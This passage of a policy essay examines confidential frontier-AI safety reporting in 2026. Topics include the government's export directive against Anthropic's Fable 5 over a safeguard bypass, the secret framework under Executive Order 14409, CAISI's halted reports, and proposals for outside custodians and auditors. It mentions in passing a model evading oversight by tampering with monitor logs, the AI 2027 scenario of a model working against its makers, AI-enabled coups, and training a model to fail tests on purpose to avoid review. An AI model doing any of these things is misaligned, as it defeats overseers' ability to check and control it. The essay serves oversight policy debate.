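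Officials had some reason to act quickly. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards, and officials had just heard that a safeguard had failed. If the bypass had been as serious as they feared, attackers could have used it while officials spent a week arguing over the evidence. Tom's Hardware, citing Semafor, reported that the White House also acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials hadn't raised this in their conversations about the bypass.

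The public can't check most of this, because the government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests the order's likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters about computer chips bound for China, but never one this broad. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Challenging it would still have been difficult, because the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which Anthropic won several of its claims against the Pentagon. Constitutional claims remain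 possible.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, without any court having ruled on the directive. Fable 5 returned to customers on 1 July.

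Anthropic said it worked with the government on a new safeguard that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It also said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, had examined the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the version the government had ordered off the market.

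Anthropic also committed to giving designated officials earlier access to its most capable models, notifying them quickly of significant bypasses, and providing computing power for government research. It described these commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Nothing in the public record shows that the government demanded them in return for lifting the controls, but the company made them on the day the controls ended.

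### The request to OpenAI

The White House also asked OpenAI in June to limit the release of its next model to users the government had approved, Semafor reported. On 26 June, OpenAI said it would give approved partners a preview of GPT-5.6 and release the model more widely in the following weeks. The government issued no order, and neither side publicly identified a particular weakness in the model.

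Officials had a general reason for caution. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes growing concern, shared by leading AI companies, that people could use frontier models to automate sophisticated cyberattacks or speed up work on biological weapons. The request was also consistent with the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409, which the president had signed earlier that month.

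OpenAI thus complied with a request that no law required it to follow, two weeks after a rival had lost its best product for declining a similar one. After the Anthropic order, an unnamed person told Axios that companies would "not screw with the White House". OpenAI may have feared similar treatment, agreed with the concern, or wanted goodwill, and its compliance alone does not show which.

### Whether reporting duties were involved

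None of these cases clearly includes all four steps.

| Step | Pentagon designation | Fable 5 directive | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials know of a weakness the public doesn't | No; the dispute was about contract terms | Yes, for about a day, because Amazon told them | None that either side has disclosed |
| They have a discretionary tool | Exclusion from military procurement | Export controls | Export controls, which they had just used on Anthropic |
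| The company can't appeal to the public | It could, and did | It could, and did that evening | Unknown |
| It complies with a request that no law enforces | No, it refused | No, it refused and then obeyed an order | Yes |

One could therefore argue that the events of 2026 show the effect of discretionary power but are weak evidence about reporting duties. In the Fable 5 case, another company's research triggered the directive, which relied on export law. The directive could have happened the same way if California had never passed SB 53. This is the better reading of the directive itself, and critics of confidential reporting shouldn't cite it as proof that filings cause coercion.

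Some details of the case support their concern. Anthropic had told officials in confidence which organisations would receive Mythos. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that officials later asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company, and that Anthropic quickly did so. If officials learned of that customer from Anthropic's list, they used a confidential disclosure to obtain something that no known order required. The request may have been sensible, but outsiders couldn't have judged it at the time.

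Anthropic was also able to describe the bypass publicly because it thought the method was harmless. If the method had been dangerous, an explanation detailed enough to persuade the public might have helped attackers. A company is therefore least able to defend itself in public when the weakness is most serious, which is when reporting laws are meant to apply.

Reporting duties would also give officials such information routinely. In June they learned of the bypass partly because Jassy happened to be on a call about something else. Under its new commitments, Anthropic will tell them about significant bypasses, and the published list of commitments doesn't limit how officials may use that information.

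However, better reporting might have prevented the June order. If officials had received a written account of the bypass and results from other models, CAISI could have checked whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. Officials who know too little may overreact, and a company has no good way to correct them if the officials won't say what they know.

### What courts allow officials to ask for

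American courts have long held that officials can violate the First Amendment without issuing an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable for young readers. The commission couldn't ban anything, but it told distributors in its notices that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the books, and he stopped selling them. The Court held that the commission's practice was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor was formally free to ignore the notices.

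*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) is closer to the problem of confidential reports. The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade people, but they may not coerce one private party into punishing another's speech. Judge Lin relied on the decision when she rejected the argument that Anthropic's dispute was only about a contract.

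According to the NRA, Vullo's department knew about violations and offered to overlook them in return for something the law didn't require. The same department will receive New York's frontier AI reports.

These rulings only partly protect AI companies, because they concern speech and related freedoms. They would probably apply to the aide who wants a company to drop its lawsuit, since the First Amendment also protects access to the courts, but they wouldn't obviously apply to an aide who asks for cheap access to the company's model or early warning of its next one.

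Someone also has to sue. The distributor and Lloyd's both gave in, and the publishers and the NRA, who had lost business and knew why, went to court. If an official presses a developer over a confidential report, there may be no third party who knows about it. The developer itself would then have to sue an official who knows its weakness. It would also need proof, and a quiet remark at a meeting leaves much less evidence than the president's and Hegseth's social media posts, which Anthropic had. Even if its argument succeeds, the developer may not be awarded damages. In 2025, an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

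### Limits on the use of reports

A legislature can instead restrict in advance how officials use a report. Congress did this in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share signs of cyberattacks with the government. The act lists the purposes for which federal agencies may use the information, such as defending against attacks and preventing deaths. It also bars federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate a company's lawful activities or to bring enforcement actions over them. Agencies may still use the information when writing cybersecurity rules.

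The protection expired in autumn 2025, and Congress renewed it about six weeks later. Information that companies had shared before the lapse stayed protected under the act.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports that hospitals and doctors make voluntarily to patient safety organisations. With narrow exceptions, nobody can obtain these reports for a lawsuit or use them in disciplinary proceedings against the person who made them. The underlying facts aren't protected, so an investigator can still prove an error in court from other evidence, such as the patient's medical record, even if the hospital also described the error in a protected report.

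Both laws protect voluntary reports, but Congress has also protected mandatory ones. In 2022 it required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and governments generally can't regulate or punish a company using information they obtained solely from such a report.

SB 53 has no such limit. Its records exemption and need-to-know rule restrict who can read a filing, but not what officials do with it. The attorney general can receive incident reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a company may have to give the first evidence against it to the office that could sue it.

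That isn't necessarily a mistake. If a report shows that a company broke its published safety commitments, many Californians would want the attorney general to act on it, and a complete ban on enforcement would let a company protect itself by confessing. A narrower rule could allow safety enforcement but bar officials from using reports in decisions about contracts, unrelated investigations or the company's political activity. It could also require them to record who opened each report, so that a judge could later check whether the aide had read about the log tampering before asking about the lawsuit. California couldn't impose these limits on federal agencies by itself, but it could refuse to give them a copy until they agreed to the limits in writing.

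## The objection that confidential reports feed secret government decisions

Leverage is mainly a danger to companies. Confidential reports can also harm the public, even when the company and the officials agree. If they alone know how capable AI has become, they can decide privately who gets to use it, whether the government should take it over, and whether to race a rival country or pause. Everyone else might learn of the decision only from its effects. Court approval, the strongest protection against leverage, would help little here, because a company that agrees with officials has no reason to take them to court.

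### How a report could lead to a secret decision

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, sets out an extreme version of this worry. Anyone who wanted to seize a state has so far needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and either group could refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work, so a leader might no longer need their cooperation. One of the main risks the paper describes is that a small group gets exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning.

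They worry about company executives as much as heads of government. They want developers to share information about what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and they want several independent parties to have access to the strongest models. By that standard, a confidential report to officials is better than no report because it informs people outside the company, but it helps less if every report goes to one office that answers to one leader.

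In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo calls for wider disclosure. He warns that a company that built AI able to do nearly any intellectual work might keep it in-house for months and tell only some employees and officials. He argues that too few safety experts could then review the company's work, and that a handful of people would gain enormous power without the usual checks.

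*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this argument with a story. A fictional company automates its own research, and the models it sells fall months behind those it uses internally. The White House gets briefings, but the public learns that the newest model may be working against its makers only when an insider leaks a memo to a newspaper. A committee of ten company leaders and officials then votes on whether to keep using the model. In one ending it votes six to four to continue, with catastrophic results, and in the other it votes eight to two to slow down. The story is not evidence that such a committee will exist, but it clearly lays out steps that could lead to one.

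Those steps can begin with an ordinary filing. Suppose the company in the log-tampering case later writes in its internal-use summary that its model now does most of its research unsupervised, and the summary reaches a few dozen officials in Washington. The officials discuss it with the company, settle on a threshold test score above which a model needs their attention, and keep the threshold secret. When the company's next model scores above that threshold, they ask the company to hold the model back and offer it only to certain agencies and contractors. Nobody has broken a law, and everyone involved may sincerely think the arrangement is temporary, but voters would notice only that a product was late.

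Telling the government less wouldn't prevent secret decisions, because the company's executives would then make the same decisions in an even smaller group. The objection is better read as an argument for publishing something at each step: that the model has reached this level, that a threshold exists, and that officials have asked for a delay. The rule Kokotajlo and Dean Ball proposed in 2024 would cover the first of these by requiring developers to announce major new capabilities before deployment.

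### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 the US government set up a federal version of the middle steps through a public document. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks, decides which models count as covered frontier models after consulting other officials.

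The agencies also had to design the framework for the order's voluntary access scheme, under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. The scheme's 30 days of government access come before release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. If officials took the full 30 days and the partners then had the model to themselves for another 30, the public would get it two months after the government.

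Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The clause applies only to that section, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export control powers against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

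Lawyers and analysts noticed early that the order left a lot unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order didn't define "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers might not know in advance whether a model would qualify, and that the public would have no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard. The firm also expected that the voluntary terms could become requirements for everyone if most companies took part.

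### The halt to CAISI's reports

Until June, CAISI was the main federal source of public information about what frontier models could do. On 9 June, a week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's account of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials were increasingly concerned that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models for the rest of the government.

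Members of both parties objected, for partly different reasons. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's involvement, but in a letter of 26 June he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure models. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked why the department had blocked CAISI's assessments and whether CAISI would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda, which its published evaluations no longer covered.

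The halt wasn't complete. In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The case for secrecy is strongest for hacking ability, yet officials evidently thought they could say something useful about it in public. Kimi K3's weights were available to download, so a warning could help its users and would give attackers little information they couldn't discover themselves. On 28 October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale AI had released a test of models' risks in chemistry, developed with CAISI under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

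Even so, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. It had no permanent leader after the year's first director lasted days and the second resigned in July. Two former officials said a White House office had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Some people told the Associated Press this could bring the center more prominence and money, while critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings.

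Companies still learn what CAISI finds about their own models and can decide whether to tell anyone. Anthropic told the public about CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards, but a developer whose safeguards did badly would have no reason to announce the result.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework was ready but declined to describe its contents. The official said that just because things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to ...".

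The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those at the meeting. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details. Uninvited companies knew nothing about it, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world".

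By then officials had been reviewing models for weeks. Besides OpenAI's GPT-5.6, they had early access to a Google cybersecurity model, according to Forlini.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that works against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) says that when the rules are secret, Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, courts can't review actions they can't identify, and a company that officials exclude can't find out why. It also says that safety researchers can't tell whether the government's reviews test for the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

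In September the White House science office released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described them as almost entirely redacted. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government on producing documents. On 30 October the administration nevertheless declined to produce the key ones, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a little-known news site, summarises the government's list of what it withheld:

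- The framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a cybersecurity law and the privilege for internal deliberations.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government identified as its record of the legal authority for the programme. It cited only the privileges for internal deliberations and legal advice.
- Another 28 records, 46 pages in all, which tell AI companies which trusted partners may have early access to a covered model. The government cited national security, the cybersecurity law and commercial confidentiality.

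The national security exemption protects only information that officials have properly classified. In August the White House official implied that the framework was unclassified. That official may have been wrong, or the framework may have been classified later. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, lets officials classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if they review each document separately and senior officials take part. By early November no court had ruled on whether any of these grounds applied.

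The 28 partner records are the closest thing in the public record to what critics of confidential reporting fear. They contain government decisions about who gets powerful AI before everyone else. According to Bot Mutiny, the government says it can withhold them because it drew the partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. **The government is thus using the confidentiality of the companies' filings to hide what it decided after reading them.** It cites the 2015 cybersecurity act, which limits how officials may use the information companies share. The act's records exemption is for threat indicators and defensive measures, and the government will have to explain how it covers a list of approved customers or a framework the government wrote itself.

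*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical abuse in which officials secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to impose such restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

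The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covered. Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill that would replace the voluntary scheme with mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The bill would put the government's authority into a public statute, but it wouldn't by itself make the reviews public.

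The events of 2026 support the middle steps of the chain better than the first and last. There is a secret threshold, and some decisions about access have gone unannounced. But the group that knows about them is larger than the one in *AI 2027* and leaks more. It includes several agencies and at least five large companies, and reporters learned of the halt at CAISI and the August meeting almost at once. OpenAI said publicly that it had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. There is also no sign that officials have secretly decided to nationalise a company or to join or leave a race, although outsiders would have trouble detecting such a decision early.

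### Reasons to keep the tests secret

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Suppose a model is covered if it completes at least 120 of the 200 hacking tasks in the classified benchmark. A developer who knew this threshold and whose model completed 125 could train it to fail six and avoid the review. If the tasks themselves were public, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer measure real ability.

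Good tests of hacking ability may contain working attacks or describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed. Detailed results could show a hostile government which model to steal and how to use it. Publishing a list of trusted partners creates a similar risk. If 100 organisations hold a model that the public can't use, an attacker can look for the one with the worst security.

Defenders of the order can add that it was never secret, so anyone can read who makes the designation, how long the government may have a model and what the order doesn't authorise. Participation is voluntary. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the framework, but it lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate.

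These are good reasons to hide test questions and detailed scores, but they don't explain why the framework is secret. Frontier developers are best placed to game its terms, and officials showed it to them. Most of those who can't see it, such as legislators, researchers and customers, have no covered model to submit. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the preview had also largely left out open-source developers, and that groups on both the left and the right wanted the framework published. Secrecy also weakens the defence based on the public order, because outsiders can't check whether the framework respects the ban on mandatory licensing.

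### Secret facts and secret rules

Separating secret facts from secret rules makes the dispute easier to judge. A secret fact is about the world, such as which attacks a model can carry out. A secret rule is a standard that officials apply to people or companies, including their own interpretation of a law. Protect Democracy draws nearly the same line in its lawsuit, where it says it wants the framework's text, the terms of participation, who the participants are, and how officials decide who gets access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

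American law gives agencies less room to keep rules secret. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act exemption protecting an agency's internal debates doesn't cover the final positions it treats as binding, which the Court called secret law. The government could reply that a voluntary framework binds nobody, or it could invoke the national security exemption, which the case didn't concern.

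The best-known modern example of a secret rule concerned telephone records. The Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, allowed the government to obtain business records that were relevant to an authorised terrorism investigation. From 2006, a court that sits in secret accepted the government's view that the records of practically every American's calls could be relevant. Anyone could read the statute, but few people would have guessed that it was being interpreted this way. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the interpretation, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn of it, but he couldn't tell them what it was.

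The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended bulk collection within a month. The government could have told the public that it read "relevant" to include everyone without naming any suspects. It answered that terrorists would then have known to avoid the phone network, so here publishing the rule would also have revealed a fact. That argument is much weaker for the AI framework, because the AI order announced that programme's existence from the start.

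Early atomic policy shows that a democracy can keep dangerous facts secret and still debate the rules in public. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the physicist Henry Smyth's report on how scientists had made the bomb. Smyth left out the engineering details but explained the general science, writing that citizens needed it to judge policy wisely. Congress then debated for months whether the military or civilians should control atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a public law, gave control to a civilian commission and imposed strict secrecy on weapons data.

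But public rules didn't give the public much say over the hydrogen bomb. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, a small group of American officials and scientists debated in secret whether to develop a far more powerful weapon. The government's main scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme, but President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the work would go ahead. The decision and the law behind it were public, but most citizens heard the arguments against the weapon only after Truman had rejected them.

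The table applies the distinction to Executive Order 14409. It lists decisions separately because officials can apply a public rule to secret facts and still announce their decision.

| Item | Type | Position in late 2026 | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | Fact | Classified | Strong |
| A model's results | Fact | Officials may share them with developers and researchers | Strong for details, weak for the general level |
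| Threshold for a covered model | Fact and rule | Classified | Moderate |
| Who makes the designation | Rule | Public | None |
| Terms of the framework | Rule | Withheld | Weak |
| Legal authority | Rule | Withheld | Very weak |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Rule | Not published | Weak |
| Names of trusted partners | Decision | Withheld | Moderate, and weaker once everyone has the model |

The threshold is the hardest item to place. Like any other rule, it determines how the government treats a company's product, but publishing an exact figure would help developers stay just below it. Officials could describe the threshold in general terms, for example as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and keep the exact score and the test tasks classified. They could also announce when a model crosses it.

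Legal advice may deserve protection while officials are still drafting an order. Once they act on that advice, they can name the statute they rely on without releasing the lawyers' memos. Both a court and a company deciding whether to take part would want to know which statute it is.

The hydrogen bomb case suggests, however, that publishing the rules is not enough. A voter who had read the whole framework still couldn't judge whether the country should race or pause without knowing roughly how capable the unreleased models were. A dated public statement that a developer's in-house model can now do most of the developer's research unsupervised would be enough to start the debate while the decision was still open. The statement wouldn't need to include the benchmark tasks or the commands a model used in an attack.

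## The case for holding safety data outside the state

Officials gain leverage and can make decisions in secret when they hold a file that few other people can read. Publishing the file would prevent this, but so would giving it to a custodian outside government instead. In the log-tampering case, the company could send its two technical pages to the custodian rather than to Cal OES. The custodian's engineers would check that the repair works, warn other developers whose monitors rely on editable logs, and announce that they had done both. Outsiders would get most of what they need, and the governor's aide would have no report to bring up when asking about the lawsuit.

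An industry body, a private auditor or a neutral research organisation could hold AI safety data instead of the government. American nuclear power, corporate accounting and aviation have each used one of them for decades.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission on the accident had urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the country joined. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), kept all its legal powers.

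INPO sends teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, to evaluate each plant against standards that often exceed the legal ones. The utility receives a written report and a numerical rating, which both sides must keep confidential, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). If the utility ignores the findings, INPO's chief executive raises them with the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. As of 2007 it had never done so, but suspension would make it harder for the utility to get insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer sponsored by the utilities, may read the evaluations at INPO's office to judge whether a plant is insurable.

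The utilities pay for INPO through dues, and in 2007 all 14 members of its board were utility executives. It's reasonable to ask why INPO would criticise the people who run it.

Joseph Rees gave the best-known answer in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO's first decade or so. After Three Mile Island, utility executives believed that an accident at the worst-run plant could shut down all the others, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. Each year, INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives how each company's plants had scored. An executive whose plants scored poorly faced peers who knew about it and whose own businesses those plants put at risk.

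Rees also found that peer pressure could fail. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly told the utility's board that management was at fault, and the two top executives left the following year. Rees called the NRC the gorilla in the closet, because utilities listened to INPO partly to avoid the regulator. Claims Journal (2010) reported that when the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling, co-chairman Bill Reilly said it would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation.

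In the early 1980s the typical American nuclear plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and by 2007 most had none. Industrial accident rates fell by a factor of seven. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, since the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Both organizations also missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had been eating into the reactor's steel lid for years.

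### How INPO's reports stayed secret

The NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read every INPO evaluation, but they couldn't take copies or base regulatory action on the evaluations, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Because the NRC had no copies, the evaluations weren't subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which covers only records that an agency has.

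INPO did give the NRC copies of other reports, about the construction and operation of nuclear plants. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, requested them. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled by seven votes to four that the reports could stay secret. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) explains that, under the new rule, commercial information a company gives the government voluntarily is exempt from disclosure if the company wouldn't customarily release it. The NRC had the power to demand such information, but this easier test for withholding it applied because INPO had volunteered it.

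Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, objected in dissent that nobody would now check whether a company's custom of secrecy was reasonable. The Supreme Court's 2019 *Argus Leader* decision made custom central for information that companies must submit, too.

*Critical Mass* is reassuring for a frontier developer because a custodian could share a report with a federal agency without making it public. But GAO found that the public had lost information under this arrangement. The NRC was issuing about 90 public safety notices a year, and over two years it dropped about 12 others, roughly one in 16 of those it would have issued, because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One of the dropped notices concerned relief valves with faulty settings at three plants. According to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, Public Citizen later compared 56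 INPO reports with the NRC's assessments of the same plants and accused the NRC of failing to address problems INPO had raised in all eight areas it evaluated.

Critics can therefore say that private custody only moves the secrecy to a less accountable body. A citizen can ask an agency for a document and sue if it refuses, but INPO has no duty to answer the public. GAO's remedy was for the NRC to publish its own notice whether or not INPO had already sent one. The NRC could then have published the valve warning while the frank interviews behind INPO's evaluations stayed confidential. The same arrangement would suit AI incidents, but it needs an agency that knows enough to write the notice.

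### The AI industry's own arrangements

AI's closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could endanger the public. The agreement would easily cover the log-tampering report, and the other members could check their own monitors within days.

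The agreement covers only the first part of what INPO does. The Forum does not inspect developers or rate them in front of their peers, and no insurer receives inspection results. A member therefore loses little by sharing nothing. Some developers also stayed outside the agreement, including Elon Musk's xAI at the time of signing, whereas INPO covers every operator.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a less independent body, an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. Companies in several industries use ISACs, which they usually run themselves, to warn each other about cyberattacks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the Department of Homeland Security would lead the AI center with CAISI and a White House cyber office. It sees the same approach in the patch clearinghouse created by Executive Order 14409, and lists confidentiality and liability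 among the questions the order leaves open. Such a center could spread warnings quickly, but it would not reduce the government's leverage if officials ran it and kept the submissions.

Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle for AI developers than it was for nuclear utilities. When the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began, most utilities were regional monopolies, so a plant in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Georgia. After deregulation brought some utilities into competition, INPO told its members not to use shared information for commercial advantage. Frontier AI developers already compete for the same customers. If one tells the others that its unreleased model has a dangerous new ability, it also reveals roughly what it will sell next. If they all then decide to delay release, a court might treat that as an agreement to restrict output.

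Congress dealt with part of this in the 2015 cybersecurity act, which lets competitors exchange signs of cyberattacks and defences against them without breaking antitrust law. The act might cover sharing the commands that blinded the monitor, but it almost certainly wouldn't cover a discussion of whether everyone should delay their next model.

### Independent auditors

An auditor avoids much of this problem because rivals don't have to see each other's files. Brundage, who leads the auditing institute AVERI, and many co-authors set out the most detailed proposal in January 2026. They want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, to check developers' safety claims using information the public can't see. Auditors would examine each developer's products, the models it uses internally, its security and how it makes decisions.

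The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The group recommends level 1, the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general. It wants the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, where auditors see more non-public information and examine the company more broadly. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

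In the log-tampering case, a level 1 auditor might test the repaired monitor in an environment the company had set up. A level 2 auditor might also read the incident records and interview the engineer who noticed the missing jobs. Neither could be sure that the company had handed over every relevant log, so the "edit problem" would remain until someone worked out how to conduct audits at the higher levels.

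The auditors could protect secrets by letting only some team members see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. AI tools might summarise records too sensitive for any outsider to read. The auditors would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions change, for example when the company replaces the monitor. Only the company, and sometimes regulators, would see the full report.

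The obvious weakness is that the company pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, earned about $25 million from it for auditing in 2000 and slightly more for other services. AI auditors could be even more dependent on their clients. An auditor with five frontier developers paying equal fees would risk a fifth of its income by offending one, compared with 0.2% for an accounting firm with 500 clients paying equal fees.

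An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more honest. Factories there had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central pool and recheck some of their readings. These auditors falsely reported compliance far less often, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't isolate the effect of payment. Random assignment also matters less when only a few auditors understand frontier models.

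Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. In the meantime, they would require auditors to disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and impose a waiting period on people moving between auditors and developers. They also want a non-profit body, modelled on the accounting board Congress created after Enron, to inspect the auditors.

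Investigators can depend on a company without being paid by it. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI gave them for free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

### California's two audit laws

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". An earlier draft would have set up a commission to write safety standards. According to the California State Assembly, AI safety groups supported that draft and technology trade associations opposed it.

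Under the final law, no company has to hire one of these organisations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets the assessed company pay market rates for the work, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues a developer over harm its model caused, the court may consider that an audit took place but needn't treat it as decisive.

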